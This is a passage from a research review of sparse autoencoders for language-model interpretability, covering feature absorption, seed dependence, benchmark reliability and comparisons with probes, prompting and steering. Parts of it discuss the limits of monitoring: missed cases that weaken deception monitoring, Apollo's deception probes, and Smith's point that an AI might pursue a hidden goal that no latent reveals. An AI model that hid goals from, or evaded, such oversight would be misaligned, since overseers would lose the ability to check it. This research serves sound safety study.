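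Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". But the parts it finds also depend on its own dictionary size and sparsity setting, so there is no more reason to consider "scientist" a basic unit than the Einstein latent. Leask and colleagues were uncertain whether basic units exist. They advised researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

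### A "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

Feature splitting gives researchers more latents to interpret. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., September 2024) described feature absorption, which makes a latent's apparent meaning wrong for some inputs.

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short". The two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when present. On the word "short", the activation is s + w. A researcher would want a dictionary with one latent in direction s and another in direction w. Both latents fire on "short" with strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ.

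Suppose the second latent's direction is instead the diagonal, (s + w)/√2. This latent can then reconstruct the activation for "short" alone, with strength √2. The first latent does not need to fire on "short", and it won't if its encoder direction is s − w, which gives 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short". Reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ, or to λ if it counts active latents. Training therefore favors a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short".

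The arrangement works because "short" always starts with S. If w could occur without s, the diagonal latent would reconstruct it badly. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four features and an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but when one feature could occur only with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

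The same pattern appears in Gemma 2 2B. In one Gemma Scope SAE, latent 6510 appears to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean it fires on every S-word and nothing else. Latent 6510 does not fire on "short", although the model can name the word's first letter. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead.

Latent 1085, which a reader would label "short", contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first removed its "starts with S" component, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

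Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents do not fire at all and one other latent clearly fires in their place. They tested first-letter identification because the correct answer is always known, but the rate for a concept such as deception could be quite different. Absorption is a risk for monitoring because someone who reads only the text on which a latent fires will not see the cases it misses.

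### Matryoshka SAEs

The main fix for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Noa Nabeshima proposed a version in a 2024 forum post, and Bart Bussmann, Nabeshima, Adam Karvonen and Nanda developed the design in a 2025 conference paper.

The method divides the latents into groups and requires the first group to reconstruct the activation by itself, then the first two groups together, and so on:

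loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_G‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the first group, x̂₂ uses the first two, and x̂_G uses the whole dictionary. A separate rule limits the number of active latents. In one standard configuration, a dictionary of 16,384 latents has groups of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,704.

If the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in the second, absorption now adds 1 to the first term of the loss. When the first latent does not fire on "short", x̂₁ is zero and its squared error is ‖s + w‖² = 2. When it fires, the error is ‖w‖² = 1.

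The design does not remove the incentive between two latents in the same group. It also creates a new problem, because the small first group has no latent for "short", and tilting the "starts with S" direction towards w can lower that group's error. If "short" made up a tenth of all S-words, the single direction that minimizes that group's error alone would tilt by about six degrees.

Later tests partly supported this fix. On SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on reconstruction and similar metrics, but substantially better on tests of how well latents separate concepts. Karvonen and Nanda helped write both the SAEBench paper and the Matryoshka paper, so this was not an independent check. The fix addresses only absorption and related problems, and gives no reason to expect that a second training run would find the same latents.

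### Features that need more than one direction

A latent has one direction and a strength, which suits a feature that is present to some degree. In May 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported language-model features that don't have this form, such as the days of the week. According to Leask and colleagues, the activations for weekday names form a cycle when reconstructed from a cluster of GPT-2 latents.

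If the days of the week lie on a circle, each day's position needs two numbers, such as (cos θ, sin θ). An SAE can represent the days with one latent each, but a list of seven latents doesn't show that Wednesday follows Tuesday. A researcher can recover the order by studying the latents as a group. Circular features are therefore a bigger problem for the idea that each latent can be understood alone than for the use of SAEs as an exploratory tool.

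### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE's training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If an SAE finds the features a model really has, training with two different seeds should produce roughly the same dictionary. Conjecture had relied on this reasoning in 2022 when it treated agreement between dictionaries as a sign that both were right.

In early checks on real models, Braun and his co-authors found that training was robust to the seed, and work on GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents in common between seeds. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, January 2025) reported much less overlap with larger dictionaries and the newer TopK rule.

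"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compared two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but with different random seeds. An algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. A pair counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. For Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared, and for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were.

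Even with seven more SAEs trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. A researcher with only one SAE could not tell which of its latents another run would have missed.

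Larger dictionaries made latents less reproducible across training runs, while longer training improved reproducibility. The TopK design improved reconstruction but made latents less reproducible than those of ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) gave a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The latents that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Those that don't reappear have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Different seeds can also find the same low-dimensional space but divide it differently. For example, two runs may learn the same plane but use different pairs of axes, one rotated from the other, so their individual latents don't match. These findings make the instability less harmful for work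 on a model's overall behaviour, but they give little support for treating a single latent as a real part of the model.

To test whether more training data makes the latents reproducible, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens. They compared these with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose. The results below are for two designs on Gemma 2 2B, including BatchTopK, a form of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens.

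| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction came close to the reference long before the latents did, and *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same order. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that another run would produce the same dictionary. More data did not consistently reduce feature absorption.

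The percentages in the table may overstate how consistent SAEs are. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matching latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights, so they probably shared a seed. More data may not fully solve the problem either, since Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens as the reference and still found only 42% of latents shared. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries converge with more data only under certain conditions, one of which is that all the best solutions to the training objective have the same directions. If several different dictionaries are equally good, more data alone can't ensure that separate runs find the same one.

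### Similar scores on random networks

Also in January 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that SAEs get similar scores on random and trained transformers. They later renamed their paper *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). The new title attributes the weakness to the metrics, which is the safer conclusion.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the text. The same word tends to produce similar activations, and a latent that fires on a single word is easy to explain and predict. Bricken and colleagues had seen many such latents in their shuffled model in 2023.

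The natural remedy is to score a random network alongside the real one and to test how a latent affects the model's output. This would show which scores are worth attention without changing SAE training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the related question of whether SAEs beat random baselines.

### Lewis Smith and the "strong" feature hypothesis

These reports concerned particular SAEs, but Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) questioned what researchers hoped a perfect SAE would give them. Smith worked on SAEs in Google DeepMind's interpretability team and published it as a personal view on 2 August 2024, two days after the Gemma Scope release.

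Smith separated two claims. The weak one is that networks represent some things as directions, which he thought the evidence supported well. The strong one is that all of a network's computation uses such directions. The strong feature hypothesis combines this second claim with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. If the hypothesis were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model. Enumerative safety depends on it. Smith doubted that many researchers would defend the hypothesis outright, but he thought they assumed it in their methods.

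Smith first objected to the idea of a single simple meaning. Even "dog" covers many breeds, and it is not obvious whether a model should have a feature for dogs, for greyhounds or for both. Enlarging the dictionary doesn't settle this, since a large enough one could give every training example its own latent. Smith also used the example of colours and shapes that Leask and colleagues later took up.

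Some useful directions may also have no meaning in terms of the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter makes sense only to someone who understands the program. If a model contains something similar, reading the text that activates the corresponding latent will not explain it.

The broadest argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. A chess program may choose a move because a search through many continuations favored it, and it may record the move without storing the reason anywhere. A system also can't rely on explicit rules alone, because if it had to look up a rule for applying every rule, it would never act. Smith extended this argument to goals. Animals behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that aim. An AI system might likewise pursue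 a goal for which it has no latent, in which case a complete list of its latents would not reveal the goal.

Smith did not conclude that SAEs were useless. They could still help find examples of worrying behaviour if only some of it showed up as directions in a model's activations, but they could not guarantee that a model was safe unless all of it did.

One reader replied that existing methods could not tell whether the strong hypothesis was false or true with features that made no sense to people. Smith answered that circular features already counted against the version in which each feature is a single direction. Its supporters could broaden the definition of a feature to include circles, but a vaguer hypothesis is harder to disprove. This seems right, and it also limits his own case. The chess program shows that a system can work without explicit reasons, but not that language models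 do so for anything that matters to safety.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have said the hypothesis "is wrong". He thought the field had moved away from the hypothesis. He also thought SAEs were still useful for exploration, but left open whether they had been worth developing.

### Which faults were public before Gemma Scope

The table sets each fault beside what the field was releasing at the time.

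| Date | Fault | Reported by | Test | Size of the effect | Releases and events around then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Feature splitting | Bricken and colleagues | Compare dictionaries of different sizes | One base64 latent becomes three | Nanda's replication, code and SAEs |
| March 2024 | Errors worse than noise | Gurnee | Replace activations with reconstructions or random points at equal distance | 2.2 to 4.5 times the change in predictions (residual stream) | Neuronpedia reopens for SAE research |
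| May 2024 | Features that are not single directions | Engels and colleagues | Examine clusters of latents | Weekdays form a cycle | Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet |
| September 2024 | Feature absorption | Chanin and colleagues | Compare latents with known first letters | Present in every SAE tested | Gemma Scope (July), Llama Scope (October) |
| October 2024 | Structured error | Engels and colleagues | Predict the error from the activation | About half of the error vector is predictable | Llama Scope |
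| January 2025 | Dependence on the seed | Paulo and Belrose | Match latents between two training runs | 30% to 42% shared | *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) |
| January 2025 | Uninformative scores | Heap and colleagues | Score SAEs on trained and random models | Broadly similar scores | The same |
| February 2025 | Latents that are not basic units | Leask and colleagues | Move latents between SAEs; train meta-SAEs | "Einstein" splits into several parts | Google DeepMind's reassessment (March) |

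Three of the eight faults were public before Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024, including Gurnee's result, reported four months earlier. The other five followed within about seven months, although some of the same researchers behind the February 2025 paper had described meta-SAEs in a 2024 forum post. When Gemma Scope came out, researchers already had reason to doubt that a dictionary could be complete, or that low reconstruction error meant a faithful copy of the model. They did not yet know that a latent that seemed clear could miss obvious cases, or that most latents in a large dictionary might not reappear if the dictionary was retrained with a different seed.

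Publicly released SAEs helped researchers find faults. Gurnee published his results on Bloom's SAEs eight weeks after Bloom released them, and the absorption paper appeared within two months of Gemma Scope's release. Seed dependence took longer to find, though retraining one of Bloom's SAEs would have cost only a few dollars. The early checks had used smaller dictionaries and a more stable design, and their good results may have made further checks seem unnecessary. Researchers could not have found the problem using Gemma Scope alone, because every SAE in the suite had started from the same seed, as its team told Paulo and Belrose.

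## Tests against simpler methods, late 2024 to 2026

An SAE with these faults could still be the best tool for some practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for evidence of this and found very little. They knew of three studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, each covering a single example, and only two in which SAEs had done worse than an alternative. In one of those two, SAE latents separated geographic facts less well than neurons did.

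### Detecting prompts about biological weapons

In October 2024, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, compared two kinds of classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. One kind used SAE latents, and the other was an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations. The comparison covered an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, using SAEs whose training data contained extra biology text.

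On synthetic prompts, the latents did about as well as the raw activations or slightly better. On a dataset labelled "human", the raw activations did slightly better for Claude 3 Sonnet. SAEs had their clearest advantage on test prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64, where the latents had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw activations 0.90. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

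The latents also made it easier to see what the classifier had learned. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. Such instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts in the synthetic data, so the classifier had learned a spurious correlation.

In another result unfavorable to SAEs, a classifier trained on only the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct did about as well as the others. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues did not investigate further but suggested that shrinkage might leave a remnant of each feature in the error. They described all of this as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline, preferable where accuracy matters more than the benefits of latents.

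### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each text, they took Gemma 2 9B's activation at layer 20 on the last token. The SAE probes used Gemma Scope latents, chosen by the size of

|average on positive examples − average on negative examples|

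The researchers kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences and fitted a logistic regression to them. As baselines, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

Testing many SAE probes and reporting the best one would favor SAEs, because some would score well by luck. The researchers therefore imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the five baselines and once with SAE probes added, and called the procedure the "quiver of arrows". Adding SAE probes can lower the recorded score. If an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation and 0.87 on the test, and the best baseline scores 0.90 and 0.89, the SAE probe is chosen and the recorded score falls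 from 0.89 to 0.87.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues were not surprised, since an ordinary probe can find a good direction by itself when it has enough examples. They expected SAEs to help under harder conditions, where starting from a few meaningful latents might keep a classifier from fitting chance patterns in the data.

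| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped at random | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
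| Shifted test data | Eight tasks with, for example, translated text or altered names | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Logistic regression did better |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared two fixed methods instead of selecting methods by validation score. They also repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope SAEs.

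One latent shows how an SAE probe can fail on shifted data. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English text, but only 0.64 in a French translation of the test text. It never fired on the French phrase, although its explanation, "mentions of living rooms", did not specify a language.

Anthropic had found the opposite, that latents generalized better across languages. Its result came from one task and from SAEs trained heavily on text about that task's subject, so both findings may be correct. But someone using an existing general-purpose SAE is closer to the situation Kantamneni and colleagues tested.

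### Early gains that better baselines removed

Some of the researchers' first results had favored SAEs. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they found a latent that fired on ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences where it disagreed with the official label were in fact ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models on 1,000 sentences suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. The SAE seemed to have an advantage in finding these apparent errors, but a logistic regression on raw activations then flagged similar sentences.

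The task in a second dataset was to tell whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text. One latent had an AUC of 0.82 on this task, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran their logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it also responded most to punctuation. An ordinary probe had therefore revealed the same accidental pattern as the latent, although Anthropic had considered latents particularly well suited to finding such patterns.

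The third gain concerned how a probe combines tokens. Anthropic had taken each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and had done the same for each coordinate of the raw activations. This treatment suits latents, which are meant to have individual meanings, but single coordinates usually have none. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave the baseline its own way of combining tokens, with two learned directions q and v:

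score = sum over tokens t of weight_t × (x_t · v), with weight_t proportional to exp(x_t · q)

Here x_t is the activation on token t. The learned direction q determines which tokens matter, and v determines what the probe detects in them. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value across tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine tokens.

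The single latent's one remaining advantage was that it was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the grammar sentences that the language models flagged as mislabelled. This would be useful if it held elsewhere, since a classifier trained on wrong labels tends to learn the errors. But the result comes from one dataset, and the general test with flipped labels showed no such benefit.

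Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has argued that evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they mostly use well-defined tasks, good labels and test data similar to the training data. This is true of many benchmarks, but Kantamneni and colleagues had deliberately tested bad labels and shifted data. Goodfire also cites Apollo Research's 2025 deception study as part of the work that leaves the value of SAE latents contested. The linear probes Apollo trained on Llama 3.3 70B separated honest from deceptive responses with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999, which leaves little room for an SAE to do better. Ordinary probes outperformed SAEs in Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent, published in March 2025.

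### Steering against prompts and fine-tuning

In January 2025, Stanford researchers published a benchmark for steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. They steered the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards each concept while the models followed ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean:

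rating = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A response that gets zero on any of the three gets zero overall. This penalises strong steering that fills the text with the concept but ruins the answer.

The simplest alternative was a prompt telling the model to include the concept. Others included fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA), a learned steering direction (ReFT-r1), and steering by subtraction (difference-in-means). The table gives the ratings for Gemma 2 9B, along with two later results for SAEs.

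| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as reported in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents, from Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, selected latents, from Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Prompting scored highest by a wide margin. At layer 31, however, the SAE scored almost as high as difference-in-means, which the field had usually treated as its rival. The benchmark's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is therefore best supported for prompting and fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues also acknowledged that inaccurate latent labels partly explain the SAE's low scores. Steering with a mislabeled latent fails even when the latent has a strong and consistent effect on the output.

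Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, developed this objection four months later. They argued that researchers had chosen latents by the text that activates them, although a latent may detect something in the input without making the model write about it. For example, one latent activates on the word "primary". Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with another latent, for hair, made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

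To find latents of the second kind, they first projected each latent's direction onto the model's vocabulary and listed the 20 tokens it should promote most. They then strongly activated the latent while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and took the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens. With p for its probability, r for its rank and V for the size of the vocabulary, they computed

output score = change in (1 − r/V) × p

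A latent scores close to 1 if it makes one of its own tokens very likely, and close to 0 if it doesn't. Requiring a score of at least 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents, which suggests that most latents are poor for steering. High scores occurred mainly in later layers.

Keeping only latents with a score of at least 0.1 raised the SAE's rating to about three times the figure in *AxBench*. Part of this increase didn't come from filtering, because Arad and colleagues got higher ratings than *AxBench* even when they used every latent. Compared with their own unfiltered results, filtering raised the rating by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filter also removes concepts whose latents score too low, while the figures for the other methods cover the full set of concepts. Filtering therefore doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards one of the removed concepts.

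A second reply, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), appeared in May 2026 with the bolder title claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatically written labels with tags that people had given to their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They looked for latents that fired often on posts with a given tag and rarely on others, and penalized false alarms heavily, so that for a tag on 1% of posts, one false alarm counted about as much as ten misses. They kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, after filtering by output score, and tuned the steering strength for each pair.

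On several forums, latents chosen this way scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. A random set of 100 latents with their old labels scored about as badly as before, so better labels and selection made a large difference. But prompting still scored higher, and its ratings also rose, possibly because the new labels were simpler. The title is accurate only if "simple baselines" excludes prompting, the simplest one. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, since Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that latents matched best and took LoRA's score from a different set of concepts.

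Their method also requires labelled data, so it loses the main practical advantage of SAEs over difference-in-means. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it more for research than for products. It is useful in research because a successful intervention confirms a latent's label. The two replies still show that *AxBench* underestimated what a well-chosen latent can do.

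### Removing knowledge

Unlearning is an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping its other abilities. SAEs looked promising for this because researchers could find the latents for a topic and suppress them. In October 2024, Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy tested the idea on small Gemma chat models using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

"Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models" reports that setting latents to zero did little and that they had to be held at negative values. Suppressing a single latent this way could remove the answers to some questions with few side effects. Covering more topics required suppressing several latents at once, which damaged other abilities at least as much as an existing fine-tuning method did. Kantamneni and colleagues count the study as one of the two negative results they knew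 of. Incomplete dictionaries may explain part of the difficulty, since the model can still use knowledge that remains in the reconstruction error or in other latents.

### Two narrow successes

The best-known practical success came from a company that wanted a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed software unusual inputs to find bugs. The company did not want the tests to contain regular expressions (regexes), a notation for text patterns, but the model kept using them. Better prompts had not fixed the problem, and neither had asking a second model to rewrite the answers.

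Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Sieve*, used SAE latents to detect when the model was using a regex and to steer it away from doing so. The SAE did better than detectors and steering directions they built from labelled examples. The SAEs they released for reproducing the result on Llama 3.1 8B took about nine hours to train on one graphics processor, using a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions.

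Marks, who had released some of the first public SAEs, thought this would be the first known use of SAEs on a problem someone had actually run into. He had long expected interpretability to help most where good labelled data are hard to get for structural reasons. He thought the data in this case were merely "tricky and annoying" to collect, and guessed that an expert in generating such data could train probes that beat the SAE.

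A reader of the study proposed an even simpler method of checking each line of output for a regex match, discarding any line that matches and generating another. That needs custom code, but so does steering with an SAE. In reply to a related suggestion, Pai said that resampling would be expensive. The study's result is good evidence that an SAE can be the more convenient tool when labelled examples are scarce, but not that it is the only one that needs few resources.

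The second success was SHIFT, a method Marks and co-authors introduced in 2024 for removing a known bias from a classifier. Suppose a researcher wants to predict people's professions from short biographies, but in the training data every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier trained on these data may learn gender instead of profession. With SHIFT, the researcher finds the latents that influence the classifier, judges which of them concern gender, and removes those. This makes the classifier rely much more on profession, without requiring biographies of female professors or male nurses.

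A simple baseline matched this result by deleting tokens that reveal gender, such as pronouns. This works when the researcher knows about the bias and can list the words that carry it. SHIFT could still have an advantage when no such list exists, or when a researcher notices the bias only by reading the latents, but the gender example cannot test that. The audit of a model with a hidden goal comes closer to such a case.

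### Why better scores did not carry over

The SAEBench tests include probing with a few latents, auto-interpretation and RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents can change one fact about something without changing others. Two more tests come from SHIFT. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a biased probe, removes the latents most associated with the bias, and measures how much the bias falls. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether other probes are unaffected.

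Newer SAE designs had improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, and Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs trained for SAEBench to check whether they had also improved probing. They compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all with about 16,000 latents at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant and was smaller than the differences between designs of similar age.

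The same experiments suggest that sparsity is one reason. Among Gemma Scope SAEs of a given size, those with more active latents made better probes. Developers usually prefer a lower L0 if reconstruction stays the same, but a very sparse code may drop information that a classifier needs. Feature absorption, which is more common in sparser dictionaries, has a similar effect. Rare concepts are also the least likely to have their own latents, even when they are what a user wants to detect.

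### Known features and random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, directly tests whether an SAE with good reconstruction has found the right features. Anton Korznikov, Andrey Galichin and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They favored the SAEs by matching their settings to the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They tested BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and TopK SAEs.

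When all features were equally common, the first three designs explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, counting a match when the cosine similarity exceeded 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible.

In a more realistic version, some features were active on 6% of the samples and others on only about three in a million. Each of the four designs explained 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common. The 9% figure that people sometimes quote for SAEs in general omits the TopK result.

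On real activations, the researchers compared trained SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed random. The frozen-decoder version keeps its random directions and learns only when to use them. The frozen-encoder version does the reverse: random weights determine which inputs excite each latent, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen version lets each decoder direction move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8. The researchers gave these summary figures for SAEs and their random baselines, mainly from Gemma 2 2B:

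| Measure | Trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If directions that have barely moved from their random starting values score this well, a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. The paper limits this conclusion to the metrics.

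The soft-frozen baseline also leaves its latents considerable room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so each latent can get much closer to a useful direction than it would by chance. Both decoder baselines also train the encoder, which determines when a latent fires, and auto-interpretation and probing depend mainly on that.

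### An audit of the benchmarks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin, who had led the work on feature absorption, ran each SAEBench test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. In one standard setting of TPP, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 to be reliably distinguished with a single run of each. For a newer probing test, based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, the required difference was less than 0.01.

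Chanin then followed SAEs through training. When the tests removed 500 latents, scores on both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. On artificial data with known features, SCR gave better SAEs lower scores when it removed many latents. He recommends that researchers stop using either test to evaluate SAEs.

The other tests were better but still often missed the small differences that developers care about. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each with three training seeds. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed.

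This weakens many positive findings about new designs. If a developer tested each variant once and reported a small lead, the lead may have come from the random seed. The case for Matryoshka SAEs also needs to be re-examined where it relies on SCR and TPP, though very different designs are easier to tell apart than variants of the same design.

Noisy tests also weaken some negative findings. They can hide real progress, so the lack of a significant trend across eight designs doesn't show that newer SAEs are no better for probing. The comparisons with simpler methods are much less affected, because the probing result uses the same 113 datasets as the most reliable test in the audit, and *AxBench* doesn't use SAEBench scores.

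Trained SAEs led the random baselines by 0.03 on both auto-interpretation and probing with few latents. Chanin measured noise at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and found that two auto-interpretation scores had to differ by 0.016 before the difference could be distinguished from noise. The trained SAEs' lead is about twice that, so it is probably real, though small. For probing with few latents, the threshold was 0.012 or 0.035, depending on how many latents the probe could use, so the lead there could be real or noise.

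## Google DeepMind's reassessment, March 2025

By early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put much effort into SAEs but could not tell how well they worked, because nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare them with. Smith and colleagues therefore chose a practical test, reasoning that if SAEs would one day help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already let researchers do something new. The team published its results on 26 March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a collection of findings it did not consider a good fit for a paper.

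### A task that should have suited SAEs

The team looked for a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability and gave SAEs a good chance of succeeding. It chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat model Gemma 2 9B IT. A prompt counts as harmful if the user asks for something harmful, even when a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) makes the model comply.

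The team's training data combined harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public dataset, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The team used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 of the same kind for validation. Another 3,850 examples were out of distribution, meaning they differed in kind from the training data. Some of these came from a collection of toxic-looking prompts that models often refuse by mistake.

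The team made the task harder by adding jailbreaks to harmful prompts and by pairing harmful text with innocuous instructions, such as a request to count the words. The out-of-distribution set used jailbreaks and innocuous instructions that did not appear in training. A classifier that had learned to recognise only dangerous vocabulary, or one particular jailbreak, would therefore do badly.

Smith and colleagues predicted that a sparse probe, which uses only one or a few SAE latents, would perform better on the unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe. This was plausible because a linear probe has a weight for each of the 3,584 numbers in this model's activations. With that many weights, it could usually separate 4,046 training examples perfectly even if the labels were random.

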